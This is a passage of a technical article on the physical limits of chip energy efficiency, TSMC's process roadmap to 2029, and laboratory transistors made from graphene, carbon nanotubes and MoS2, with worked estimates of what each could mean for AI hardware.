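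The central result is 4.7e15 4-bit operations per joule. To compare this with the H100's 16-bit speed, Ho and colleagues divide by 16, because multiplying two 16-bit numbers by the simplest method takes 16 times as many one-bit multiplications:

4.7e15 ÷ 16 ≈ 2.9e14 operations per joule

The H100 does about 1.4e12 operations per joule, so energy efficiency could still improve about 207-fold. The standard deviation of this estimate is 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five either way, so the range within one standard deviation is roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

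GPU efficiency has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement would take around 21 years from the H100's release in 2022, so this limit would not affect AI before the 2040s.

However, most of the improvement depends on advances that the industry does not yet expect. The least optimistic values for voltage, wire length and wire capacitance all match the roadmap's projections for the 2030s. With those values and 300 wires per operation, the middle of the range, the formula gives:

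2e-10 F/m × 1.9e-7 m × 300 × (0.6 V)² ≈ 4.1e-15 joules per 4-bit operation

That is only about 11 times as efficient as the H100, after the same conversion to 16 bits. The remaining factor of nearly 20 would have to come from lower voltages and from wires that are shorter or better insulated than the roadmap predicts. Wire capacitance per metre has barely changed since at least 2007.

The 207-fold figure also depends on the number format. Going from 16 to 8 bits only doubles an H100's speed, while the theoretical minimum energy falls fourfold, so the remaining possible improvement at 8 bits is about 410-fold.

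Ho and colleagues mainly count the wires inside the arithmetic circuits, so their estimate largely leaves out the energy used to read external memory. It also excludes analogue computing, optical connections and engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes.

Energy efficiency also limits how cheap computing can become. Ho and colleagues estimate that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and that the electricity to run it for five years cost $3,000. Without better efficiency, even a free chip would reduce the total cost only elevenfold.

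### Better gates and power from the back

TSMC, Intel and Samsung are replacing the FinFET with the gate-all-around transistor. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin, and the gate touches it on three sides. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each one. This gives the gate more control over the channel and reduces leakage, so engineers can make the transistor smaller. TSMC's 2 nm process, N2, is its first to use this design, according to *TSMC's 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production* (Jacobs).

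The next change is backside power delivery, which moves a chip's power wires to the other side of the wafer. In most chips, power and signal wires share the metal layers above the transistors, and power loses some voltage on its way down through them. Moving the power wires shortens their route and leaves more room for signals. AnandTech's *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026* describes three versions, from the Belgian research institute imec, Intel and TSMC. *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (Sean, 2026) reports that Intel already ships its version on its 18A process.

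TSMC will introduce backside power with its A16 process, nominally 1.6 nm (the A stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre). *TSMCのA16プロセスの詳細が判明！ 性能向上の主因はトランジスタではなく裏面電源供給（SPR）にあり？* (大原, 2026) suggests that most of A16's improvement comes from the new power wiring, since TSMC has kept the same basic transistor structure.

The figures below come from TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* and an announcement by TSMC (2026). A designer can choose the extra speed, the power saving, or some of each, but not both in full.

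| Process | Compared with | Extra speed at the same power | Or power saved at the same speed | Density | Production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | N16 | Up to 30% | 55% | 3 times (logic) | 2018 |
| N2P | N3E | 18% | 36% | 1.2 times (logic) | 2026 |
| A16 | N2P | 8–10% | 15–20% | Up to 1.1 times (chip) | Ready in 2026 |
| N2U | N2P | 3–4% | 8–10% | 1.02–1.03 times (logic) | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | Up to 15% | Up to 30% | Over 1.2 times (logic) | 2028 |
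| A13 | A14 | Not given | Not given | 6% less area | 2029 |

The first two rows each cover about three years of progress. Power savings have shrunk from 55% to 36%, and the density gain has nearly disappeared by comparison.

TSMC also plans A12, a version of A14 with backside power, for 2029. It expects logic made on A12 to be 2.3 times as energy-efficient as logic on N3P, an improved 3 nm process, according to Hardwareluxx's *TSMC Europe OIP 2026* (2026). This agrees with the company's figures for the individual steps. N2P uses 36% less power than N3E. 张 reports that A14 uses up to 23% less than N2P, and backside power should save another 15% to 20%:

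1 ÷ (0.64 × 0.77 × 0.80 to 0.85) ≈ 2.4 to 2.5

N3P is slightly more efficient than N3E, so 2.3 is about right. That figure is still a manufacturer's projection for a process three years away.

N3P entered production in late 2024, so a 2.3-fold gain by 2029 works out at about 18% a year. Hardwareluxx's *Advanced Silicon, Stacking und Packaging* reports TSMC's estimate of a 4.2-fold efficiency gain from N7 to A14, or about 15% a year over ten years. Epoch AI assumed in its 2024 power forecast that AI chips would do 28% more computation per watt each year. Better transistors can provide more than half of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and the rest has to come from other improvements.

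Under these plans, silicon will keep improving while new transistors are developed. A laboratory transistor twice as efficient as today's 3 nm silicon would therefore have no advantage over the silicon TSMC expects to make in 2029.

Newer processes reduce power use more reliably than they reduce the cost per transistor. N2P fits only 15% more transistors onto a typical chip than N3E, so each transistor costs less only if the price of a wafer rises by less than 15%. In 2023 Asterisk cited a consultancy's estimate that the cost per transistor had stopped falling in 2011, with the 28 nm process, and had risen since.

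### Stacking transistors

Further ahead, chipmakers plan to put one transistor on top of another. CMOS logic uses two types of transistor, one that turns on when the gate voltage is high and one that turns on when it is low. They normally sit side by side. A complementary field-effect transistor (CFET) stacks them, which could roughly double transistor density without shrinking either one.

SemiWiki's *TSMC A16 Process Technology Wiki* lists CFETs among TSMC's plans after A16 but gives no date. The processes TSMC has announced for the years up to 2029 use the current gate-all-around design or refinements of it, so TSMC's first CFETs will probably arrive in the 2030s.

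Stacking transistors would save space, but the shorter wires would reduce power use only a little. If each transistor used about the same energy to switch, a chip with twice as many in the same area would produce nearly twice as much heat. Designers would have to cool it better or leave more of it idle.

TSMC does not plan to use High-NA EUV, ASML's newest and most expensive type of lithography machine, for any process through 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). Asterisk had reported a prediction that lithography would reach its limits around that year.

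### Production at 2 nm in late 2026

TSMC began volume production of N2, its 2 nm process, in the fourth quarter of 2025. N2 brought in 8% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, up from 3% in the second, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. Total sales were $46.7 billion, so N2 earned about $3.7 billion, three times as much as it had in the previous quarter. The 3 nm process still earned four times as much as N2. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in October that 2 nm yields were good and that capacity would more than double in 2027, 张 reports.

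Samsung also makes 2 nm chips. Its Exynos 2600 processor went into some Galaxy S26 phones in early 2026, according to VnEconomy's *TSMC sẵn sàng sản xuất chip A16 từ cuối năm nay* (2026). But Samsung has postponed its 1.4 nm process from 2027 to 2029, according to International Business Times Australia's *TSMC Completes 1.6nm A16 Chip Process*.

Reports on A16 give different dates. In April, Tom's Hardware said it had been delayed to 2027, but in August International Business Times Australia reported that mass production would begin in the fourth quarter of 2026. In the most recent account, from the end of November, 张 reports that TSMC says A16 is ready and expects to increase production around the end of the year. The first chips should appear about a year later. Nvidia is reportedly the first customer and plans to use A16 for its Feynman GPUs. The earlier dates probably differ because some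 refer to the factory being ready and others to customers' products.

Nvidia's Rubin chips use 3 nm wafers, so its AI chips will probably not benefit from gate-all-around transistors or backside power before late 2027.

### Where the gains in AI chips came from

AI chips have improved much faster than transistors. The step from the H100 to Nvidia's Blackwell shows how, because both generations use the same process node. An H100 does about 1e15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, while a Blackwell chip does about 8e15 at 4 bits. This eightfold gain breaks down as follows:

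| Source | Gain |
|---|---|
| 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers | About 4 times |
| Two large dies in one package instead of one | About 2 times |
| Better transistors | Almost none |

Blackwell's second die uses more silicon and more power. A Blackwell chip draws about 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for the H100, so it does only about 1.4 times as much arithmetic per watt at the same number format.

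Smaller number formats save energy because the chip has to move fewer bits and multiplication becomes much simpler. A basic 16-bit multiplier needs 256 one-bit multiplications, while a 4-bit one needs 16. Halving the number of bits cuts these multiplications to a quarter, but in practice it has only roughly doubled a chip's speed, partly because chips add up the results at higher precision.

These formats also ease the memory bottleneck. Blackwell reads about 2.4 times as many bytes per second as the H100, and a 4-bit parameter takes up a quarter as many bytes as a 16-bit one. Blackwell can therefore read nearly ten times as many 4-bit parameters per second as the H100 can read 16-bit ones.

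Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. Models become less accurate as their numbers use fewer bits, so developers may not be able to apply both remaining halvings to every part of a model.

Chip design has more room for improvement. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it does per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them are for 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times as many as a bare multiplier needs. The rest handle tasks such as control and data storage. More specialized chips can omit some of them, but a chip designed too narrowly for today's models could run future ones poorly.

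Links between chips can also keep improving. TSMC now makes CoWoS packages with 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure. It plans packages of 14 times that area for 2028, with room for about ten large processor dies and 20 stacks of HBM. More of the traffic between dies can then stay inside the package, where it is faster and uses less energy.

Hardwareluxx reports that TSMC expects larger packages and stacked chips to increase the computing power of one package 87-fold in five years and its HBM bandwidth 34-fold. Much of that growth would come from using more silicon. If energy efficiency improved only 2.3-fold, the package would need about 38 times as much power (87 ÷ 2.3), so some of the projected gain presumably comes from lower-precision arithmetic or better design. Such packages would do little to relieve a shortage of wafers or electricity.

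Memory bandwidth would also fall further behind arithmetic speed. Starting from the H100's 300 FLOP per byte, the break-even point would rise to about 770 (300 × 87 ÷ 34), so the chip would have to do more than twice as many operations on each byte to keep its arithmetic units busy.

Engineers have worked around similar limits before. In 2023, Asterisk calculated that training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 if memory bandwidth kept growing at its old rate. It described a scenario in which GPT-5 arrived in 2040, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025.

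### Why a better transistor helps less than it seems

Moving data often takes more energy than calculating with it. Ho and colleagues give these approximate costs, where a picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule:

| Operation | Energy |
|---|---|
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | 0.15 pJ |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 0.6 pJ |
| Reading one bit from DRAM | 5 pJ |
| Sending one bit to another chip | 1–10 pJ |

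Reading a 16-bit number from memory takes about 80 pJ, as much energy as 500 arithmetic operations. When a chip serves a single user, it does about one operation for each byte it reads. It uses 40 pJ to read the byte and 0.15 pJ for the arithmetic, so better arithmetic circuits would save almost no energy. At the H100's break-even point of 300 operations per byte, reading and arithmetic use nearly equal amounts of energy.

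The same figures give a rough energy budget for an H100 working at full speed:

Arithmetic: 1e15 operations/s × 0.15 pJ = 150 watts

Memory: 3.35e12 bytes/s × 8 bits × 5 pJ ≈ 134 watts

That leaves about 416 of its 700 watts for moving data around the chip, control circuits, leakage and everything else. The energy figures are only illustrative, and few programs use the arithmetic units and the memory fully at the same time, so the true shares vary.

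In 2004, Magen and colleagues measured a processor's switching power and found that wires took about half of it. Ho and colleagues think the share has grown since, because transistors have shrunk while the capacitance of a given length of wire has stayed the same. They also cite a 2014 measurement in which leakage was less than 2% of processor energy.

The saving from a better transistor depends on the share of energy it affects:

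saving = share of energy × (1 − 1 ÷ improvement)

Suppose logic switching takes 30% of a system's energy, and a new transistor uses a tenth as much. This would cut the system's energy use by 30% × 0.9, or 27%. With the same power supply, the system could do 1.37 times as much computing. Even a transistor that used no energy would raise this only to 1.43 times.

For a data centre, which needs about 1,700 watts per H100, 30% is a generous assumption:

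| What becomes ten times as efficient | Share of data-centre power | Power saved | Computing from the same power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic circuits only | 9% | 8% | 1.09 times |
| Logic switching, at the assumed share | 30% | 27% | 1.37 times |
| Everything in the GPU except memory | 33% | 30% | 1.43 times |

Reduced cooling would add a little to these savings.

A transistor that worked at a lower voltage would save energy in the chip's wires as well as in the transistors. At 0.35 volts instead of 0.7, both would use a quarter as much energy per switch. If that applied to everything in the GPU except memory, it would save about 25% of the data centre's power. But with the limit of 60 millivolts per tenfold change in current, 0.35 volts allows fewer than six such changes, and the transistor would still have to leak very little when off and carry enough current when on.

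## Laboratory tests of graphene transistors

Graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, carries current extremely well, but that current is hard to turn off. Researchers have worked on this problem for about two decades.

### Why plain graphene does not switch off

Each carbon atom in graphene bonds to three neighbours in a honeycomb pattern, using three of its four outer electrons and leaving the fourth free to move across the sheet. Mobility is a measure of how easily charge moves, defined as its speed divided by the electric field pushing it, in cm²/Vs. Graphene has high mobility at room temperature because vibrations of its stiff lattice barely disturb the moving electrons. It also keeps its mobility in films as thin as 0.4 nm, while silicon loses mobility rapidly at the nanometre scale, according to *Epitaxial graphene transistors on SiC substrates* (2008). Thin channels are useful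 because the transistor's gate has more control over them.

In a semiconductor, most electrons sit in a range of energies where they cannot carry current. To conduct, an electron needs enough energy to cross the band gap into a higher range. The gap is about 1.1 electronvolts (eV) in silicon and zero in graphene, where the two ranges touch. A gate can reduce the number of mobile charges in graphene, but at room temperature many remain, so a plain graphene transistor carries roughly a tenth of its full current even when switched off as far as possible.

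That would be ruinous in a processor. Suppose each of an H100's 80 billion transistors carried 10 microamps when on, and half of them were off at any moment. At 0.7 volts and an on/off ratio of 10, leakage alone would use:

40 billion × 1 microamp × 0.7 V = 28,000 watts

The whole chip normally draws 700 watts. An on/off ratio of 10,000 would cut the leakage to 28 watts, and a ratio of a million would cut it to about 0.3 watts.

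### What else a logic transistor needs

Standard logic also needs two types of transistor, n-type and p-type, which turn on at opposite gate voltages. Graphene transistors tend to conduct at both, so manufacturers would need a reliable way to make each type.

The metal contacts must pass current easily. An energy barrier called a Schottky barrier often forms where a metal meets a semiconductor, and it blocks much of the current. The gate also needs a very thin insulator that doesn't disturb the charge moving beneath it. Avoiding this disturbance is harder with a channel one atom thick, because all of its charge is next to the insulator.

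Finally, the transistors have to be nearly identical across a wafer. If one in a million failed, a chip with as many transistors as an H100 would contain 80,000 broken ones.

### Ways to open a gap

Cutting graphene into narrow ribbons confines its electrons sideways, which opens a band gap that grows as the ribbon narrows. Scientific American's *Graphene Finally Gets an Electronic On/Off Switch* reported in 2015 that ribbons and similar shapes had produced gaps of up to 0.1 eV, too small for electronics. According to APS Physics, such narrow ribbons are hard to mass-produce. Rough edges also scatter the electrons and reduce mobility.

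Newer ribbons perform much better. *Ultra-Long Homochiral Graphene Nanoribbons Grown Within h-BN Stacks for High-Performance Electronics* (2024) describes ribbons grown between layers of boron nitride, an insulator that protects them. Transistors made from them had mobilities of 1,400 to 4,600 cm²/Vs and on/off ratios between a thousand and a million. These figures are impressive for individual devices, but the thousandfold spread in on/off ratio would be a serious problem on a chip. Such ribbons are typically 2 to 5 nm wide, and small differences in width change the band gap.

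Another method opens a band gap by applying an electric field across two layers of graphene, which gives the layers different energies. Researchers have observed this gap with infrared light. It reaches only about 0.25 eV, and each transistor needs an extra gate to maintain the field.

Bonding graphene to a crystal can also open a gap. When manufacturers heat silicon carbide, silicon evaporates from the surface and the remaining carbon forms graphene. Using an electron microscope, Paidi, Joly and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Site-Specific Orbital Symmetry Breaking in Epitaxial Graphene on Silicon Carbide* that about a quarter of the atoms in the lowest layer, called the buffer layer, bond to the silicon below. Those atoms no longer contribute freely moving electrons. The bonding usually introduces disorder, which traps charge. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2024) report in *Ultrahigh-mobility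 semiconducting epitaxial graphene on silicon carbide* that mobility in the buffer layer was only about 1 cm²/Vs before 2024, and that attempts to open a gap by attaching other chemicals to graphene never produced a viable semiconductor.

The nanoribbon paper gives a formula for how much a gap helps:

on/off ratio ∝ e^(gap ÷ 2kT)

At room temperature, 2kT is about 0.052 eV, so each additional 0.1 eV improves the ratio about sevenfold.

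| Gap | Improvement over no gap | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 eV | 7 times | Ribbons before 2015 |
| 0.25 eV | About 130 times | Two layers in an electric field |
| 0.6 eV | About 110,000 times | Buffer layer, 2024 |
| 1.1 eV | Nearly 2 billion times | Silicon |

Real transistors also depend on their contacts, insulator and defects, so the formula gives only a rough guide.

### Fast transistors for radio

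Graphene had its first success in transistors for radio signals. An amplifier strengthens a varying signal and never has to turn off completely, so graphene's lack of a band gap matters much less. Engineers rate these transistors by their cutoff frequency, above which they no longer amplify current. In 2010, IBM reported a graphene transistor with a cutoff of 100 GHz. *Epitaxial Graphenes on Silicon Carbide* (2010) noted that researchers had already made high-frequency transistors across whole wafers, but that logic devices needed far more development.

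杨 (2026), in *我国科研人员研制新型高频晶体管刷新全球纪录*, reports that a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Metal Research measured a cutoff frequency of 132 GHz in a graphene radio transistor, a record for this type of device. Current flows vertically from silicon through a graphene sheet into germanium, and the barriers at the two junctions control it. Based on modelling, the team claims the design could exceed 1,000 GHz.

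These frequencies do not indicate how fast a processor would run. Silicon transistors can have cutoffs of several hundred gigahertz, but processors run at a few gigahertz because each clock cycle must be long enough for a signal to pass through a long chain of transistors and wires.

### How the 2024 team grew its graphene

The best-known attempt to make graphene suitable for logic came from Tianjin University and the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech). Lei Ma and Walt de Heer supervised the work, which appeared in *Nature* in January 2024. In Yicai Global's *[Exclusive] Tianjin University Team Led Research on World’s First Functional Graphene Chip*, Ma said the results dated from the second half of 2021.

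Zhao and colleagues set out to make the buffer layer more orderly. They stacked two silicon carbide chips in a small graphite crucible, with the silicon side of one facing the carbon side of the other. Each chip measured 3.5 by 4.5 mm. The team heated them in three stages:

| Temperature | Surroundings | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 900 °C | Vacuum | Cleans the surface |
| 1,300 °C | Argon | Forms regular steps with terraces about 0.2 micrometres wide |
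| About 1,600 °C | Argon | Merges the steps into large flat terraces covered by the buffer layer |

The narrow gap between the chips traps most of the silicon vapour, which in the usual process keeps escaping and leaves a disordered surface. Atoms can then leave the surface and return until they settle into a stable arrangement, and the graphene grows aligned with the crystal.

The semiconducting layer covered about 80% of the chip, which had roughly one-fiftieth the area of an H100 die. The layer's largest step-free areas were around 0.5 by 0.3 mm. Zhao and colleagues argue that the layer is so stable that it should in principle be able to cover a whole wafer, but they did not make one that large.

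### Measured and predicted performance

The team measured the band gap by holding a fine metal tip just above the cold surface and recording how the current changed with voltage. They found a gap of 0.6 eV, with no detectable defect states inside it.

The team measured mobility on ungated graphene bars, typically 300 micrometres long and 30 wide. Oxygen on the surface pulled electrons out of the graphene and left "holes", which behave like positive charges. The team applied a magnetic field to work out how many charges were moving and how easily. The best sample reached 5,500 cm²/Vs, but others were much lower, partly because of contamination from the chemicals used to pattern chips. Samples patterned through a metal stencil had markedly fewer defects.

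The team also built a transistor with an aluminium oxide insulator and a top gate. It performed far worse than the bare material. The better figures in the last column below come from a calculation that assumes an ideal insulator.

| | Measured transistor | Calculated transistor |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | 22 cm²/Vs | 4,000 cm²/Vs (assumed) |
| On/off ratio | About 10,000 | Over 1 million |
| Gate voltage for each tenfold change in current | 155 millivolts | 60 millivolts |
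| Current when on | 15 nanoamps | Not given |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the low mobility to scattering by the insulator and to Schottky barriers at the contacts. Both problems may be fixable, but the insulator and contacts are among the hardest parts of a transistor to make.

The measured device would not work well at the voltage of a modern chip. Its gate voltage must change by 155 millivolts to change the current tenfold, so an on/off ratio of 10,000 takes 620 millivolts. That leaves only 80 millivolts of a 700-millivolt supply to raise the current further. Silicon transistors come much closer to the limit of 60 millivolts per tenfold change.

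The current is also very small. The wire attached to an average H100 transistor has a capacitance of about 4.8e-17 farads, on the figures that Ho and colleagues give. Charging it to 0.7 volts with 15 nanoamps would take:

4.8e-17 F × 0.7 V ÷ 15e-9 A ≈ 2.2 nanoseconds

A silicon transistor supplying 10 microamps would do it in about 3 picoseconds, more than 600 times faster. A better-designed graphene transistor could carry more current. The article does not give this transistor's dimensions, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall comes from its shape and how much from its contacts.

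### Why ten times the mobility does not mean ten times the speed

Zhao and colleagues describe the mobility of their material as ten times that of silicon, but the ratio depends on whether the comparison is with silicon's electrons or its holes. Mobility in pure silicon is about 1,400 cm²/Vs for electrons and about 450 for holes. *Vibrational properties of epitaxial graphene buffer layer on silicon carbide* (2025) notes that the graphene figure is for holes. That figure is 12 times silicon's hole mobility but only 4 times its electron mobility.

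Mobility also stops predicting speed in very short transistors. With 0.7 volts across a channel 20 nm long, the electric field is 350,000 volts per centimetre. A mobility of 5,000 cm²/Vs would then imply:

5,000 × 350,000 = 1.75 billion cm/s, or 17,500 km/s

Speeds calculated from mobility are too high for both graphene, where electrons move at only about 1,000 km/s, and silicon, where they level off at around 100 km/s. Graphene could still be faster than silicon at this size, but the mobility figures don't show by how much. The bonds that open graphene's band gap may also lower the maximum speed of its electrons.

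Faster transistors would speed up only part of a chip. If the wires accounted for half of the delay in a circuit, transistors that switched ten times as fast would make the circuit about 1.8 times as fast:

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 1.8

The chip would then use more power unless its voltage or capacitance fell. Memory would still limit its speed when it served a language model to a few users.

### The team's claims and outside assessments

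The universities claimed much more in their announcements than the measurements supported. Tianjin University said the transistors "basically meet the current industrial application requirements", which is hard to reconcile with a current of 15 nanoamps. Georgia Tech's announcement, republished as AAU's *Researchers Create First Functional Semiconductor Made From Graphene*, compares charge moving through silicon to a car on a gravel road, and charge moving through the new material to a car on a freeway. De Heer likened the work to the Wright brothers' first flight. The announcement does not mention that mobility fell about 250-fold in the transistor.

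Two researchers who had not taken part in the work were more cautious. In a commentary that *Nature* published with the paper, quoted by van Gerven (2024) in *Graphene may challenge silicon after all*, they wrote that the material "isn't intended to replace silicon-based electronics". They suggested a narrower use, placing logic next to the power circuits that companies already build on silicon carbide. De Heer agreed that he was not trying to replace silicon, but still saw potential in mainstream electronics.

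Andrea Ferrari of the Cambridge Graphene Centre told Chemistry World that the layer is a semiconductor only while it remains bonded to silicon carbide. Peeling it off would mostly turn it back into ordinary graphene. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this. When they inserted hydrogen beneath the layer to break its bonds, the band gap disappeared.

In response, de Heer proposes leaving the graphene where it is and placing a very thin layer of silicon on top. That might work, but a chip factory would need to add silicon carbide wafers and a furnace step at 1,600 °C to its process. Ferrari's objection is therefore strong for AI processors but much weaker for power electronics, where silicon carbide is already the standard material for some devices.

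### What has followed since 2024

Published follow-up work is mostly about the material and how to connect it to other parts of a device. *High-quality hexagonal boron nitride selectively grown on patterned epigraphene by MOVPE* (2024) reports growing a flat, clean insulator on top of graphene on silicon carbide. This addresses one cause of the 2024 transistor's low mobility, but the paper does not present a better logic transistor.

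Graphene on silicon carbide normally has too many extra electrons for a gate to remove them all. In *Programmable Doping in Epitaxial Graphene Devices*, a Georgetown University team offset these electrons by exposing the graphene to nitric acid vapour, then sealed the molecules in under aluminium oxide. The transistors still lack a band gap because the team used ordinary graphene.

Scientists also don't yet fully understand how the semiconducting layer behaves. Paidi and colleagues found that bonding to the crystal distorts the electronic structure of both the bonded carbon atoms and their neighbours. They call this incomplete understanding "a fundamental obstacle" to the layer's industrial use. *SpectraFormer* (2026) introduces software that picks out the layer's signal in measurements made with laser light, which could help researchers check its quality.

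As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a transistor in this material that improves on the 2024 one, even though the team had its main results by 2021. Other thin materials have advanced further. In June 2026, imec, ASML and TSMC reported that 94% of the devices on a full 300 mm wafer worked (James, 2026, *Post-silicon era gets closer as industry giants crack the 2D transistor scaling*).

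### Earlier breakthroughs from Georgia Tech

Georgia Tech researchers had announced usable band gaps in graphene twice before. In 2012, Edward Conrad and colleagues grew graphene ribbons over steps about 20 nm deep in silicon carbide. Where the graphene bent, in sections 1.4 nm wide, it had a gap of around 0.5 eV. The team inferred the gap from the energies of electrons that light knocked out of the material, and did not build a transistor. Conrad said that if they could make one transistor, they could potentially make millions, according to MRSEC, the American research programme that helped fund the work. But de Heer, a member of that team, wrote in the 2024 paper that efforts to make high-quality semiconducting ribbons had not succeeded.

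In 2015, Conrad and colleagues reported a band gap above 0.5 eV in the buffer layer. The gap was very sensitive to growth temperature and vanished when they grew the layer 20 °C cooler. Conrad said colleagues were already making transistors with on/off ratios of about a million, according to a Chemistry World article that Scientific American republished.

Later results did not support this. *Epitaxial Graphene Buffer Layer Electronic Devices*, a conference abstract, reports that the layer's repeating pattern trapped the charge in the gated devices. Zhao and colleagues cite a mobility of 1 cm²/Vs for the earlier material, a figure from a 2018 Georgia Tech thesis. Their own transistor had an on/off ratio a hundredth of the one Conrad had described nine years earlier.

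The 2024 paper is still a real advance, because it reported a several-thousandfold increase in the buffer layer's mobility and included a transistor. But all three announcements presented a good measurement of the material as a sign that useful devices were near, and the first two did not lead to any.

### Graphene as wiring and as a heat spreader

Graphene does not need a band gap to carry current or heat, so it could be used for those purposes in chips sooner than in transistors. It can carry very large currents without breaking down. Zhao and colleagues also showed they could turn part of their semiconducting layer into ordinary graphene, so a transistor and its wiring could be parts of one continuous sheet, which would avoid some of the problems with metal contacts.

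A single sheet has too much resistance to replace copper, however. The team's best sample had a resistance of 125 ohms per square, which is the resistance between opposite edges of a square piece of any size. They found similar values in ordinary graphene on the same crystal. A copper film 20 nm thick has about 1 ohm per square, or perhaps 3 in a narrow wire, where electrons often hit the edges. One graphene sheet therefore has around 40 times the resistance of the narrow copper wire.

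Stacking graphene sheets would lower their resistance, and so would adding charge to them. Chip researchers have also tried coating metal wires with graphene, which can slow the drift of metal atoms that eventually breaks the wires. Better wires could make chips faster and last longer. They would do less to reduce energy use, because the energy needed to charge a wire depends on its capacitance and voltage rather than its resistance.

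Graphene's thermal performance also depends on where it is. A freely suspended sheet conducts heat up to ten times as well as copper of the same thickness. On silicon dioxide, a common insulator in chips, measurements put the advantage at only about 1.5 times, because contact with the surface damps the vibrations that carry the heat. At 0.34 nm thick, such a sheet moves as much heat as:

0.34 nm × 1.5 ≈ 0.5 nm of copper

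It would take about 2,000 graphene sheets to match a copper layer 1 micrometre thick. Phone makers already use thick graphene-based films to spread heat. In an AI chip, similar films could even out hot spots and perhaps let designers pack dies more closely, but the data centre would still have to supply the same power and remove the same heat.

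## Laboratory processors made from carbon nanotubes and 2D semiconductors

Carbon nanotubes and 2D semiconductors already have a band gap, so transistors made from them can switch off properly. A 2D semiconductor is a crystal one or a few atoms thick, such as molybdenum disulfide (MoS₂), in which a layer of molybdenum lies between two layers of sulfur. University groups have built small working processors from each, which nobody has done with graphene.

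### Why a thin channel helps

In a very short transistor, the drain is so close to the source that its voltage can pull current through the channel even when the gate is off. A thinner channel reduces this leakage because all of it lies close to the gate. Engineers estimate how far the drain's influence reaches with this formula:

characteristic length = √(permittivity ratio × channel thickness × insulator thickness)

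The permittivity ratio compares how strongly the channel and the insulator respond to an electric field. It is about 3 for silicon and silicon dioxide. With 1 nm of insulator, a silicon channel 5 nm thick has a characteristic length of 3.9 nm. With the same ratio and insulator, a channel 0.65 nm thick, the thickness of one layer of MoS₂, has a characteristic length of 1.4 nm. As a rough rule, the gate has to be about four characteristic lengths long to keep control of the channel, or about 15 nm for the thicker channel and 6 nm for the thinner one. Both gates can be shorter if they surround the channel.

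Silicon loses mobility as it gets thinner, which limits how thin chipmakers can make it. Ilya Zavidovsky of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, quoted by the Russian news site CNews, puts the minimum at about 2 nm. He says MoS₂ could make chips hundreds of times more energy-efficient. MoS₂ might reduce leakage by that much, but a chip would still have to charge its wires at nearly the same voltage, which would limit the total saving.

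A carbon nanotube is a sheet of graphene rolled into a tube 1 to 2 nm wide. Rolling the sheet restricts how electrons can move around the tube, which opens a band gap in about two-thirds of nanotubes. The others behave like metals. Charge travels along a nanotube with few collisions, so a nanotube transistor could deliver the same current at a lower voltage. Running at 0.5 volts instead of 0.7 would halve the switching energy.

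*Modern microprocessor built from complementary carbon nanotube transistors* (Hills, Lau et al., 2019) cites projections that nanotubes could make digital systems about ten times as energy-efficient as silicon. Researchers usually measure this efficiency as energy multiplied by delay, so a tenfold gain could mean about a third of the energy and three times the speed. If logic switching takes 30% of a data centre's power, cutting switching energy to a third would allow about 1.25 times as much computing from the same supply.

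### Four small processors

Hills and colleagues, most of them at MIT, built a 16-bit processor called RV16X-NANO from 14,702 nanotube transistors. It ran every type of instruction in its design and printed "Hello, world!" The team ran it at 10 kHz because the test equipment could not go faster, and design software predicted a maximum of 1.19 MHz. The chip drew 969 microwatts, mostly from leakage, or about 97 nanojoules per clock cycle. Small silicon processor cores use around 0.01 nanojoules per cycle, roughly a ten-thousandth as much. Even at the predicted top speed, leakage alone would use about 0.8 nanojoules per cycle.

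A Peking University team built a chip for the kind of arithmetic that AI models use. *A carbon-nanotube-based tensor processing unit* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a grid of small units, made from 3,000 nanotube transistors, that multiply 2-bit numbers and add up the results. A small neural network running on the chip recognised handwritten digits with up to 88% accuracy, using 295 microwatts. Simple software classifiers get more than 90% on the same test.

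Si and colleagues simulated a larger, 8-bit version of their carbon nanotube chip, which they expect would run at 850 MHz and do a trillion operations per second per watt. Live Science's *Specialist 'carbon nanotube' AI chip built by Chinese scientists* reports that efficiency as if it were the existing chip's. An H100 does nearly three times as many 8-bit operations per watt. But the simulated chip would use a 180 nm process, which silicon makers introduced around 1999, so the result would still be impressive if the team could build it.

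The largest 2D processor, RV32-WUJI, comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. *A RISC-V 32-bit microprocessor based on two-dimensional semiconductors* (Ao et al., 2025) reports that it uses 5,900 MoS₂ transistors and a library of 25 types of logic unit. *Researchers Develop Atomically Thin 32-Bit RISC Processor* (All About Industries) gives the exact transistor count as 5,931. The processor executes standard 32-bit instructions but adds numbers one bit at a time, so at its clock rate of 1 kHz it can do only about 30 additions per second. It draws 0.43 milliwatts, or 430 nanojoules per cycle. All its transistors are n-type, so some of its circuits draw current even when nothing is switching.

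This was still much more complex than earlier 2D circuits. The Chinese trade site Laoyaoba says the previous record for 2D digital logic was 115 transistors, set by TU Wien in 2017, while Ao and colleagues say earlier 2D circuits had up to a few hundred.

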